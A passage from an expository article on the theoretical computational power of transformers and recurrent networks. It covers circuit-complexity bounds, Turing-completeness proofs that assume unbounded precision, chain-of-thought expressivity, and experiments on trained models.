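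The reduction turns a logical formula into a list of permutations whose product leaves the cups alone if the formula is false and moves all five in a particular cycle if it is true. If lists *A* and *B* do this for two parts of the formula, the sequence *A*, *B*, undo *A*, undo *B* does it for their AND. When either list does nothing, the rest cancels out. Otherwise, with suitably chosen cycles, the sequence gives another five-cup cycle. Four cups are not enough for this construction. Permutations of four objects break down into stages that only require counting modulo 2 or 3, which threshold circuits can do at constant depth.

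Evaluating a formula is also NC1-complete. Chiang gives the example (0 ∧ ¬1) ∨ (¬0 ∧ 1), which is true. A transformer can check whether such a formula's brackets are in the right places, but it can evaluate formulas of every length only if TC0 = NC1. The table also lists some of the harder problems that Merrill and Sabharwal discuss. L contains the problems solvable with memory proportional to log *n*, P those solvable in polynomial time, NP those whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and #P the problems of counting such solutions.

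| Problem | Complete for | What puts it outside uniform TC0 |
|---|---|---|
| Composing permutations of five objects | NC1 | conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Evaluating a Boolean formula | NC1 | conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Connectivity in an undirected graph | L | conjecture that TC0 ≠ L |
| Satisfiability of Horn clauses (simple if-then rules) | P | conjecture that TC0 ≠ P |
| Satisfiability of general formulas | NP | conjecture that TC0 ≠ NP |
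| Permanent of a matrix | #P | proved by Allender in 1999 |

The conjecture in the first two rows implies those in the next three, since NC1 lies within L, L within P, and P within NP. The reverse doesn't hold. If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, fixed-depth circuits could track five cups but might still be unable to decide graph connectivity.

The permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones is the number of ways to choose one 1 from each row so that no two share a column. Allender's proof requires a strict form of uniformity, in which a program can answer questions about the circuit in time proportional to log *n*. Chiang's bound places transformers in exactly that version of TC0. Together, the two theorems show unconditionally that no transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial precision can output whichever binary digit of the permanent is requested for matrices of every size.

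### The status of TC0 and NC1

AI systems settled many open questions in complexity theory in 2026, but as of early December they do not seem to have settled whether TC0 differs from NC1. The complexity theorist Fortnow (2026) reported in *Open No More* that in October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics. The index in Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists results on depth-three circuits and a quantum version of AC0, but none that separates TC0 from NC1.

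In November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the 1970s. Circuits built from addition and multiplication gates therefore need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent. The result does not carry over to Boolean circuits, which can work with the individual bits of a number and may be much stronger. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

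Existing methods also have known limits. Random restrictions and polynomial approximation produced the lower bounds of the 1980s for AC0 and some slightly larger classes. According to *Improved Circuit Lower Bounds and Quantum-Classical Separations* (2024), Razborov and Rudich showed these methods cannot prove a superpolynomial bound against TC0. Theorists can prove only slightly superlinear lower bounds for threshold circuits. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks showed in the 1990s that a threshold circuit of depth *d* needs about *n*<sup>1 + *c*<sup>−*d*</sup></sup> wires to compute parity, with *c* around 2.41. At depth 10 the exponent is 1.00015. Yet Chen and Tell proved in 2019 that a bound of this form for an NC1-complete problem, with *c* arbitrarily close to 1, would separate TC0 from NC1.

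Most theorists expect TC0 and NC1 to differ, but AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 2026 is a reason for caution about such expectations. The hypothesis, a widely used conjecture, held that the satisfiability problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports going from 97% to 95% confidence in P ≠ NP after the refutation, then to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result. Neither result bears directly on whether TC0 and NC1 differ.

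### What logarithmic depth adds

Permutations can be grouped in any way as long as their order is kept. A network can combine the first permutation with the second while it combines the third with the fourth, then combine the results, as in the parity tournament. A list of 1,024 permutations takes ten rounds. A transformer whose number of layers grows in proportion to log *n* can therefore track five cups through a list of any length. The same method simulates every finite automaton, because each input symbol acts as a map from old states to new ones, and these maps can also be combined in pairs.

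Doubling also solves graph connectivity. In the first round, the network records which points share a direct link. In each later round, it checks for every pair of points whether some third point connects to both. After *k* such rounds, it has found every connection of up to 2<sup>*k*</sup> links. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proved that transformers with depth proportional to log *n* can do both kinds of computation.

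Logarithms grow slowly, so even a modest number of layers may go a long way. The next table shows how long a list of permutations a network could handle if each round of the tournament took a given number of layers:

| Layers per round | Longest list with 32 layers | Longest list with 80 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 billion | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 2 | 65,536 | 1.1 trillion |
| 4 | 256 | about 1 million |
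| 8 | 16 | 1,024 |

A network can also save layers by combining more permutations at once, but this requires more width. There are 120 permutations of five objects, so a lookup table for composing two has 14,400 entries and one for composing four has 207 million. Combining 1,024 permutations takes ten rounds in pairs but five in groups of four. Doing it in one round would require a lookup table with 120<sup>1,024</sup> entries. If TC0 ≠ NC1, as conjectured, no method can keep the depth constant and the size polynomial for all lengths. The conjecture does not determine which row of the table applies to a particular network.

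### What networks learn in practice

Training may fail to find a circuit even if one exists. Bingbin Liu, Jordan Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, trained transformers of various depths to simulate 19 automata on sequences of 100 symbols. The networks succeeded with far fewer layers than steps, so they must have found parallel shortcuts instead of following each automaton step by step. These shortcuts were brittle, though, and a network trained on parity could fail when the test strings were longer or contained a different proportion of ones. Parity is in TC0, so the complexity bound cannot explain those failures.

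Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, compared architectures on groups of 60 elements, including the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. For each sequence length, they looked for the fewest layers that reached 90% accuracy on new sequences. On the permutation group, a recurrent network needed only one layer at every length they tried. Transformers needed more layers as the sequences grew, and so did two kinds of state-space model, an architecture that resembles a recurrent network but can be trained in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) found that the depth transformers needed to train successfully on this kind of task closely followed the predicted logarithmic growth.

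Trained networks can learn a method much like the tournament. Belinda Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained and fine-tuned language models to compose permutations and then examined their internal values. The models consistently learned one of two methods. The first closely resembles the tournament. The second works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which excludes half of the possible answers, and then uses a similar tournament to choose among the rest. Models that learned the first method tended to generalise better.

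Merrill and Sabharwal suggested using such experiments to test conjectures. If a transformer trained on a supposedly hard problem generalised perfectly to harder instances, that would suggest the problem is in TC0 after all. For five cups this would be weak evidence, because a 32-layer network could succeed on quite long lists by the tournament method even if TC0 ≠ NC1.

### What language models solve without written reasoning

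The bound covers a single pass, so it no longer applies once a model writes intermediate tokens and reads them back. Greenblatt (2025) made models answer fairly easy competition problems immediately in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 50% reliability on problems estimated to take a strong student about 3.5 minutes. This time horizon had been doubling roughly every nine months. The student times came from the model's own estimates, so the 3.5-minute figure is less certain than the doubling rate.

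In a related test, Greenblatt asked questions that chain facts together, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. No tested model did much better than chance on four-step questions. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

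The asymptotic bound gives no reason to attribute the failure at four steps to fixed depth, because a fixed-depth circuit can do four lookups, or any other constant number. GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro are probably both transformers with a fixed number of layers, so the same bound would apply to both, yet their scores on two-step questions differ by a factor of six. The explanation more plausibly involves where training stores the facts. If a model looks up Tesla's age in a late layer and the table of elements is stored in an earlier one, the model gets the age too late to use it in the second lookup.

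Extra width can also help. Greenblatt found that adding meaningless filler tokens to the prompt raised Opus 4.5's score on the mathematics problems from 45% to 51%. The filler adds positions where the model can compute in parallel, without adding layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal caution that transformers may easily solve the excluded problems when *n* is small. For practical lengths, the relevant comparison is between the number of layers and the number of steps that a task needs in sequence. That number of steps is small for tasks with a tournament-like shortcut, but other tasks have no known shortcut. One example is repeated squaring, in which each step squares a number and keeps the remainder after division by a large number whose factors are secret. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed it in 1996 as a puzzle that takes a set amount of time however many computers work on it. A 32-layer network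 that could do one squaring per layer would complete 32 squarings in one pass. Nobody has proved that a faster method doesn't exist, but until someone finds one, computing the result of 1,000 squarings is probably beyond a single pass of that network, even though the input is only a few hundred digits long.

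## Turing-completeness proofs that need unbounded numerical precision

Several theorems state that neural networks with a fixed number of parameters are Turing-complete, meaning that for every computable function, some network of the given kind computes it on inputs of every length. These theorems assume numbers with unlimited digits, so they don't contradict the limits on circuits and finite automata. In the oldest of these proofs, the digits of two numbers store what a Turing machine would keep on its tape.

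### A stack inside one number

Two stacks can simulate a Turing machine's tape. A stack is a list that a machine can read and change only at the top, where it can push a new symbol on or pop the top one off. The left stack holds the symbols to the left of the machine's head, with the nearest on top. The right stack holds the symbol under the head, followed by the symbols to its right. To move right, the machine pops a symbol from the right stack and pushes the symbol it writes onto the left stack. An empty stack means that the tape is blank from there on.

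Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, showed how a recurrent network can store a whole stack in the output of one unit. Their units add up weighted inputs and apply a clipped activation σ, which turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1, and leaves everything in between unchanged. A stack of bits *b*<sub>1</sub>, *b*<sub>2</sub>, ..., *b*<sub>k</sub>, listed from the top, becomes the number

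$$q = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{2b_i + 1}{4^i}$$

Written in base 4, this number has a digit 1 for every 0 on the stack and a digit 3 for every 1. The empty stack is 0. The string 10110 becomes 0.31331 in base 4, which is 893/1024, or about 0.872. Each stack operation then takes only a little arithmetic:

| Operation | Formula | Result for the stack 10110 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top bit | σ(4*q* − 2) | 1 |
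| Check that the stack is not empty | σ(4*q*) | 1 |
| Pop the top bit *b* | 4*q* − 2*b* − 1 | 125/256, the code for 0110 |
| Push a bit *b* | *q*/4 + (2*b* + 1)/4 | for *b* = 0, 1917/4096, the code for 010110 |

The network can read the top bit because the code leaves a gap, with *q* at least 3/4 when the bit is 1 and less than 1/2 when it is 0. Ordinary binary would leave no gap, since 0.1000 and 0.0111... can be arbitrarily close, and no activation with a fixed slope could give 1 for one and 0 for the other. Binary would also give an empty stack and a stack of zeros the same code.

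The network must also choose between operations, for example popping a stack only when the machine's rule calls for it. Multiplying the result of the pop by a control signal *c* that is 0 or 1 would do this, but the units can only add. Siegelmann and Sontag use clipping instead. The new value of the stack is

$$\sigma(4q - 2b + 3c - 4) + \sigma(q - c)$$

When *c* is 1, the second term is zero and the first is the popped stack. When *c* is 0, the −4 makes the first term negative, so clipping sets it to zero and the second term leaves *q* unchanged.

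A network of this kind takes four steps to simulate each step of the machine, plus some time to read the input. Its size depends only on the machine's rule table. For a two-stack machine with *s* states, the network has 12*s* + 50 units. Siegelmann and Sontag estimated that 84 states are enough for a universal machine. By that estimate, which they called very conservative, a network of 1,058 units with fixed weights can run any program.

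Such a network also has the limits of a Turing machine. No algorithm can decide for every network of this type whether a particular unit will ever output 0, because such an algorithm could also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. With finite precision, whether the unit will ever output 0 is decidable in principle, because the network has finitely many states and must eventually repeat one.

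### How many symbols fit

A base-4 digit takes two bits, so a stack of *k* symbols needs about 2*k* significant bits. The last bit is always 1, so none of them can be left out. The bfloat16 format has 8 significant bits, counting the unstored leading 1, so it holds 4 symbols. A 32-bit float has 24 significant bits and holds 12 symbols, and a 64-bit float has 53 and holds 26. The exponent bits add no room because *q* stays between 1/4 and 1 for any nonempty stack.

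The string 10110 is already too long for bfloat16. Its code, 893/1024, needs ten significant bits, and rounding changes it to 892/1024, which is the code for 1011. This loses the 0 at the bottom of the stack but leaves the parity unchanged. Rounding can do worse. Suppose a bfloat16 stack holds 1111, with code 255/256, and the network pushes a 0. The exact result is 511/1024, which rounds to 1/2. Popping the 0 then gives 4 × 1/2 − 1 = 1, which is not the code of any stack. Popping a 1 from it gives 4 × 1 − 3 = 1 again, so the network can keep popping 1s forever.

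In the version of the construction that starts with the input already on a stack, a network with 64-bit numbers could accept at most 26 bits of input. A universal machine's input includes the program it is to run, so the 1,058-unit network would have no room for most programs. Adding units to store more numbers would increase capacity only in proportion to the number of units added. A tape of a million symbols takes about two million bits, however they are divided among the units.

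### Weights with infinitely many digits

Siegelmann and Sontag restricted the weights in the 1992 paper to rational numbers, because arbitrary real weights would let a network compute functions that no Turing machine can. One example is the uncomputable function from the discussion of circuit families, which has one fixed answer for each string of *n* ones and gives 0 for every other string. A single real number can encode all the answers for strings of ones, with 3 as its *n*th base-4 digit if the answer for *n* ones is 1, and 1 if that answer is 0. A network with that number as a weight can copy it onto a stack, pop one symbol for each input bit after the first, and read the answer off the top. If the input contains a zero, the network outputs 0. This takes time proportional to the length of the input.

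The extra power comes entirely from the weight, which contains infinitely many answers that no algorithm could have put there. *Analog computation via neural networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994) shows that networks with real weights can compute anything in exponential time, since one weight can list the answer to every possible input and the network can pop entries until it reaches the right one. In polynomial time, they can solve exactly the problems in P/poly, the class solved by non-uniform circuit families of polynomial size. A weight can list the descriptions of the circuits in order, and the network pops entries until it reaches the circuit for the current input length, then evaluates it.

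The polynomial limit comes from how errors grow. In one step, a small change in a weight or a value grows by at most a constant factor, so a run of *T* steps depends only on a number of leading digits proportional to *T*. For each input length, a circuit with those digits built in can reproduce the run.

Physical noise would remove this power because every pop multiplies any error in the stored number by four. If the number is wrong by one part in a billion, the error after 14 pops is about 0.27, which is larger than the gap of 1/4 between the codes for 0 and 1. Making the noise a thousand times smaller lets the network read only five more symbols. Noise limits the rational networks in the same way, so it removes the unlimited tape as well as the uncomputable weight.

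Real weights add much less computational power in a network without loops, where a run has a fixed number of steps. Maass (1997), in *Bounds for the Computational Power and Learning Complexity of Analog Neural Nets*, showed that in loop-free networks of constant depth with piecewise-linear activations, rational weights with polynomially many bits can replace arbitrary real weights if the inputs and outputs are bits.

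### A transformer that looks up its own history

Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) extended the result to transformers in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*. They used the original transformer design, in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder then produces output vectors one at a time, reading all the earlier ones at each step. Their network has one encoder layer and three decoder layers, and the decoder produces one vector for each step of the Turing machine.

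Each vector records the machine's current state, the symbol under its head and the direction of its last move. From these records, the decoder works out the next one:

1. The first layer applies the machine's rule table. A small feedforward network turns the current state and symbol into the new state, the symbol to write and the direction to move.
2. The second layer finds where the head is going. Attention gives equal weight to all the steps so far and averages their moves, counting +1 for right and −1 for left. After *n* steps, this average is *c*/*n*, where *c* is the number of the cell the head moves to next.
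3. The third layer finds what is written there. Attention selects the most recent step at which the head was at cell *c* and copies the symbol that the machine wrote at that step.

While the machine is still reading its input for the first time, the decoder copies the symbols from the encoder instead.

The third layer needs a score that is best for the right cell and, among visits to that cell, best for the latest one. The network knows only the averages *c*/*n* for the current step and *c<sub>m</sub>*/*m* for each earlier step *m*, where *c<sub>m</sub>* is the cell at which the head was then. It cannot compare these directly because they have different denominators. This is why Pérez and colleagues give the network the values *n*, 1/*n* and 1/*n*<sup>2</sup> as part of its position encoding, the numbers that tell a transformer where in the sequence a token is. Multiplying *c*/*n* by 1/*m*,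 and *c<sub>m</sub>*/*m* by 1/*n*, gives both the denominator *nm*. Attention then picks the step with the smallest value of

$$\left|\frac{c - c_m}{nm} + \frac{1}{3n^2m^2}\right|$$

If the cells differ, the first fraction is at least 1/*nm* in size and dominates. If they match, it vanishes and leaves the second fraction, which gets smaller as *m* grows. Suppose the head has visited cells 0, 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1 and is about to move to cell 2:

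| Step *m* | Cell at that step | Value of the expression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.343 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.086 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.00103 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.00037 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.028 |

The expression is smallest for step 5, which is the correct step. If the head has never been at the new cell, the expression is smallest for the current step. The current step can't be a real match, because the machines in the proof move at every step, so the network treats it as a sign that the cell is blank.

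The vectors in this design have 2|*Q*| + 4|*Σ*| + 11 entries for a machine with |*Q*| states and |*Σ*| symbols. Siegelmann and Sontag mention a universal machine by Minsky with seven states and four symbols. The formula gives 41 entries for that size, or somewhat more once the machine is adapted to the proof's conventions. A few layers and a few dozen numbers per vector are therefore enough for universality if precision is unlimited, so the number of parameters is not what keeps a large language model from being universal.

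### Precision as an address

This proof spreads the tape over the growing list of decoder outputs instead of storing it in a single number. *Attention is Turing Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021) makes this explicit by requiring every output to represent a letter from a finite alphabet, as a language model's tokens do. Each output can then carry only a fixed amount of information from one step to the next. The network needs high precision only to find the right entry in the list.

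An address takes far fewer bits than the tape. The closest scores are those of two visits to the same cell two steps apart, which differ by about 4/(3*n*<sup>5</sup>) late in a run of *n* steps. If the head is about *n*/2 cells from the start, the two terms that should cancel are each about 1/(2*n*), so a rounding error in either can be larger than the difference between the scores. Avoiding this takes roughly 4 log<sub>2</sub> *n* significant bits. For a million steps that is about 78 bits, compared with two million bits for a stack of a million symbols.

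Ordinary number formats still become too imprecise after relatively few steps. By the same estimate, the lookup can go wrong after about 80 steps with 32-bit floats and about 12,000 with 64-bit floats. In bfloat16, even the position number fails at 257, which rounds to 256. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) also reports that rounding can break constructions with logarithmic precision at short context lengths, even with 32-bit numbers.

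Pérez and colleagues themselves argue that their transformers are not Turing-complete with fixed precision. Without position values, this kind of attention depends only on the proportions of the symbols in the input. It can't distinguish *aabb* from *aaabbb*, for example, although only the first has an even number of *a*s, so it can't compute parity. Fixed precision allows only finitely many position values, so adding them just enlarges the alphabet, and attention still depends only on the proportions of the symbols. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) later avoided growing precision by letting the context window grow and adjusting the position encoding to its length.

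### Recurrence in disguise, and true softmax

In 2020, Bhattamishra, Patel and Goyal proved transformers Turing-complete by showing that they can simulate a recurrent network built with Siegelmann and Sontag's construction. The decoder outputs the network's state as a vector and reads it back at the next step. The tape is again stored in the digits of a few numbers, so their precision must grow with the amount of tape used. This works only if the decoder can read back the full vector. The decoder would lose the tape's contents at the first step if it were limited to the finite alphabet that Pérez and colleagues required in 2021, as would a language model that passes on only its chosen token.

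Pérez and colleagues also relied on hard attention, which gives all the weight to the token with the highest score, or divides it equally among tokens that tie. Real transformers use softmax, which gives every token some weight based on the differences between scores. In this proof, those differences become tiny. At step 1,000, the scores for two visits to the same cell can differ by about 10<sup>−15</sup>, and recent visits to neighbouring cells score only about a millionth lower. Softmax would give all these visits nearly the same weight and return a blend of the symbols written during them.

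Multiplying the attention scores by a large enough constant brings softmax close to hard attention. Brösamle and Eckstein point out that in constructions of this type, the constant has to grow polynomially with the length of the context, so no single set of weights works for every length.

Brösamle and Eckstein know of only one proof, by Jiang and colleagues (2026), that keeps true softmax and fixes the depth, width and weights. The precision it requires grows in proportion to the number of steps the Turing machine takes, and the number of tokens grows exponentially. If each step doubled the number of tokens, a run of 50 steps would take about 10<sup>15</sup> of them. The theorem shows mathematically that softmax itself does not prevent Turing-completeness, but the construction is useless as a model of how a transformer could run a program in practice.

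### What the theorems establish

*Transformers and Turing Machines*, a set of lecture slides by Chiang, Rawski and colleagues (2024), calls the slogan "Transformers are Turing-complete" too informal. The slides replace it with the claim that a transformer decoder with hard attention, position embeddings and intermediate steps can simulate a Turing machine. The intermediate steps matter as much as the precision, because one pass of the decoder carries out only one step of the machine and longer computations require repeated passes. The simulation therefore doesn't change the results about what a single pass can compute.

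The proofs are about expressive power. They show that an idealised network can simulate any Turing machine, using weights constructed by hand from the machine's rule table. This includes universal machines, so some weights make the idealised network a general-purpose computer. The proofs don't establish whether training would find such weights. Cui and colleagues add that a network whose precision grows with its input is really a series of different networks, which raises a separate question about deployed models.

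The theorems therefore give little support to the idea that training searches over all programs with a preference for short ones. That idea needs a link between a program's length and how easily training finds weights that implement it. The proofs show how to translate programs into weights, but even a short translation could be practically impossible to reach through the small adjustments of gradient descent. Pérez and colleagues note that Turing-completeness does not ensure that a network can learn algorithms in practice.

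Constructions that use a number's digits as a tape look especially hard to learn. They need weights such as 4 and 1/4 to be almost exact, because each pop multiplies small errors, and ordinary rounding destroys the stored symbols after a few pushes. Trained networks seem to make little use of such fine precision. In memorisation experiments by Morris and colleagues, doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised storage by less than 10%.

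Brösamle and Eckstein tested the role of precision more directly. They trained small transformers to imitate a search algorithm for difficult Sudokus, writing out every step. Six-layer models trained on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens performed poorly long before reaching that length. Using 32-bit numbers should have helped if the models lacked the precision to find earlier steps, but the accuracy curves stayed essentially the same. Adding two layers instead gave good accuracy up to the full length. These models benefited from more computation per token rather than more precision, though the experiment covered only one task and one family of small models.

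## What written reasoning steps and loops add

All the transformer proofs above rely on repeated passes, in which each output becomes part of the next input. Language models work the same way whenever they write more than one token. A chain of thought is the sequence of intermediate tokens that a model writes before its answer.

### From one pass to many

When a transformer with *L* layers reads existing text, information moves up one layer at a time, so the longest chain of operations passes through *L* layers however long the text is. Writing tokens lengthens this chain because the top layer's output determines each token, which then enters the bottom layer at the next position. After *T* written tokens, the chain can pass through up to *T* × *L* layers, all using the same *L* sets of weights. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so writing 1,000 tokens allows a chain of up to 32,000 layers.

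The added depth requires almost no extra gates. A circuit for Llama 3 8B with a full window of 8,192 tokens has about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> gates. These gates form 32 layers if a user supplies the whole text, but roughly the same number can form a chain of up to 262,144 layers if the model writes nearly all of it.

Only the written token returns to the bottom layer, and in Llama 3 it carries just 17 bits. Later positions can also read earlier results through attention, but only in a higher layer than the one that computed them. The written tokens therefore have to contain useful intermediate results. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) use this to explain an earlier experiment in which models did no better when they wrote a row of dots before answering than when they answered directly, since dots carry no results and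 so add no depth.

### How power grows with the number of steps

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from a given number of written tokens. They write CoT(*t*(*n*)) for the class of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve by writing about *t*(*n*) tokens on inputs of length *n*. TIME and SPACE are the corresponding classes for Turing machines with limited time or memory. Their main result is

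$$\text{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \text{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \text{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

A Turing machine can also simulate the transformer in time of about *t*(*n*)<sup>2</sup> + *n*<sup>2</sup>, ignoring logarithmic factors, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. Together these bounds give a ladder:

| Tokens written | What transformers can solve | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | some problems in TC0 | TC0 |
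| About log *n* | no known problem that they can't solve without writing | L |
| About *n* | everything a Turing machine solves in linear time, including every finite automaton | time of about *n*<sup>2</sup>, memory of about *n* |
| About *n*<sup>2</sup> | also connectivity in directed graphs | time of about *n*<sup>4</sup>, memory of about *n*<sup>2</sup> |
| Any polynomial in *n* | every problem in P | P |

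For an input of 8,192 tokens, ignoring constant factors, log *n* is 13 tokens, *n* is 8,192 and *n*<sup>2</sup> is 67 million. The last row describes an exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class, the first that Merrill and Sabharwal knew of. They add that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is probably infeasible in practice.

A finite automaton shows why about *n* tokens help so much. To compute the parity of 10110, the transformer writes the automaton's state after each bit: Odd, Odd, Even, Odd, Odd. Each time, it reads the previous state from the token it has just written, uses attention to find the next input bit, and applies the rule table with its feedforward step. To track five cups, it likewise writes the new arrangement after each move. A fixed number of layers is then enough for a list of any length, whether or not TC0 equals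 NC1.

Li and colleagues show why a logarithmic number of tokens adds so little. If each token is a 0 or a 1, there are only *n* possible sequences of log<sub>2</sub> *n* tokens. A circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the one the transformer would have written, so its depth stays constant. This argument is of little use for real models, because ten tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary have about 2<sup>170</sup> possible sequences.

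The Turing machine simulation resembles the one by Pérez and colleagues, in which the network represents a head's position *c* only as the fraction *c*/*n*. Merrill and Sabharwal remove the changing denominator with layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales a vector to a fixed length. The pair (*c*/*n*, 1/*n*) points in the same direction as (*c*, 1), so the rescaled vector depends only on *c*. Two rescaled vectors have an inner product of exactly 1 if they stand for the same cell and less than 1 otherwise.

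The construction still needs precision that grows with log *n*. The inner product for cells 3 and 4 is 0.997, but for cells 1,000 and 1,001 it is only 5 × 10<sup>−13</sup> below 1, a difference too small for a 32-bit float to represent. The construction also needs hard attention and a slightly modified form of layer normalisation.

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves, under similar assumptions, that raising the number of reasoning tokens from *r*(*n*) to *r*(*n*)<sup>1+ε</sup> makes new problems solvable, for every *r*(*n*) of at least *n* and every ε > 0. For example, transformers that write about *n*<sup>1.01</sup> tokens can solve problems that those limited to about *n* tokens can't. The proof is by contradiction. If the extra tokens added nothing, padding the inputs with blank tokens would show that the same holds for ever larger numbers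 of reasoning tokens, which would eventually contradict the classical theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have more time.

### One gate per token

Li and colleagues prove a similar result for transformers whose numbers have a constant number of bits. In a single pass, these transformers can compute only functions in AC0. If they write *T* tokens, and the number of values representing each token grows with log *n*, they can compute any function that has a Boolean circuit of *T* gates.

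In the proof, each written token is the output of one gate. The position encoding at each step contains the type of the next gate and the indices of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two input values, and the feedforward step applies the gate. For the parity of the two bits 1 and 0, the transformer writes 1 for the OR gate, 0 for the AND gate, 1 for the NOT gate and 1 for the final AND gate. Eight-bit parity takes 28 tokens.

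The position encoding thus contains the entire circuit. Each input length can have a different circuit, so the theorem covers non-uniform families. With polynomially many tokens, these transformers solve exactly the problems in P/poly, the same class that Siegelmann and Sontag's networks with real weights solve in polynomial time. The network has to store more as the circuit grows, so the theorem does not describe one set of weights that works at every length.

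Li and colleagues trained small transformers on four tasks, including composing permutations of five objects and repeated squaring. Without a chain of thought, accuracy on the permutation task mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing among five objects. Shallow networks learned the task well when they used a chain of thought.

A chain of thought also gives the network more training signal, which could have explained the improvement. To test this, researchers trained other networks to predict the same intermediate results without ever reading them back as input. Those networks did better than networks trained only on final answers. But on the three tasks thought to be hard to parallelise, they did clearly worse than networks that read their own steps. The benefit therefore seems to come largely from the extra sequential computation.

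### The context window as a queue

In these proofs, either the precision or the width of the network grows with the input. Li and Wang keep both constant. They prove that a transformer of constant bit-size (the number of parameters times the bits per parameter) can simulate any Turing machine if its context window is long enough.

They do this by simulating a Post machine, which has a finite set of states and a queue instead of a tape. At each step, the machine removes the symbol at the front of the queue, and its rule table determines the next state and the symbol to add at the back. A fixed-length context window works the same way, because the oldest token drops out whenever the model writes a new one.

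A Post machine can store a Turing machine's tape in its queue as a loop that begins at the head. Suppose the queue is 1, 0, 1 and the Turing machine replaces the 1 under its head with a 0 and moves right. The Post machine removes the 1 from the front and adds a 0 at the back, which gives 0, 1, 0, with the symbol now under the head at the front. To move the head left, it has to bring the last symbol to the front by moving all the others to the back, one at a time. One Turing machine step can therefore take as many Post machine steps as there are symbols in the queue.

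The transformer needs only one layer with one attention head. Each token stands for a symbol together with a state. To write the next token, the network does the following:

1. The position encoding gives the oldest token in the window the value 2, the newest token the value 1 and all others 0. These values serve as attention scores.
2. Hard attention selects the token with the highest score, which is the oldest, and copies its symbol.
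3. The feedforward step combines this symbol with the state in the newest token, looks up the rule and outputs the new symbol and state.

If the input is shorter than the window, no token has the value 2 at first. The network then writes blanks until the window is full.

A Post machine can recognise palindromes, for example, which no finite-precision recurrent network can do at every length. On each trip round the queue, the machine erases the first remaining symbol, stores it in its state and compares it with the last remaining symbol, which it then erases too. A string of 1,000 bits takes about 500 trips of about 1,000 tokens each, so the transformer writes about half a million tokens but never needs a window much longer than 1,000.

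In general, if a Turing machine runs for *t*(*n*) steps and uses *s*(*n*) cells of tape, the transformer needs a window proportional to *s*(*n*) and writes a number of tokens proportional to *t*(*n*) × *s*(*n*). The converse is easier to prove. A Turing machine can simulate the transformer by storing only the tokens in the current window, plus a similar amount of working space. With WINDOW[*s*(*n*)] for the problems that constant-size transformers solve with a window of that order, and for any non-decreasing *s*(*n*) ≥ *n*,

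$$\text{WINDOW}[s(n)] = \text{SPACE}[s(n)]$$

The window therefore has to grow with the memory a computation uses rather than with its running time. A million-step computation on 1,000 cells would need a window of roughly 1,000 tokens, where Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs about a million. However, the transformer would have to write up to a billion tokens instead of a million. Li and Wang leave open whether a constant-size transformer with a window this short could need only a number of tokens proportional to the running time, *t*(*n*).

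Memory can grow much more slowly than time. Li and Wang give the example of Sokoban puzzles, which a computer can solve with polynomial memory but probably not in polynomial time. They add, citing work on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that such problems might even take exponential time. An OpenAI system refuted that hypothesis in October 2026 (Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026), so it no longer supports the exponential estimate. The refutation doesn't show that polynomial time is enough, and Li and Wang's theorem doesn't depend on the hypothesis. Williams showed a smaller gap in 2025 without relying on any conjecture. Some problems that need memory *s* take nearly *s*<sup>2</sup> steps on a Turing machine.

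Li and Wang also apply their theorem to a universal machine. This gives a single set of weights that can run any program included in the prompt, as long as the context window is long enough for that computation.

The position encoding still has to change with the window length. It must always assign the value 2 to the oldest token, so when the window grows from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, the 2 moves from distance 999 to distance 1,999. A simple formula gives the new encoding, and all other parameters stay the same. But the transformer doesn't extend its own memory as it runs, so someone has to choose the window length in advance.

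The proof also uses hard attention. With softmax and a window of 1,000 tokens, scores of 2, 1 and 0 would give the oldest token only 0.7% of the weight. This problem is much milder than in the proof by Pérez and colleagues, where the differences between scores shrink towards zero. Here the scores are whole numbers, and multiplying them all by 10 would raise the oldest token's share to 99.995%.

### Softmax and ordinary rounding

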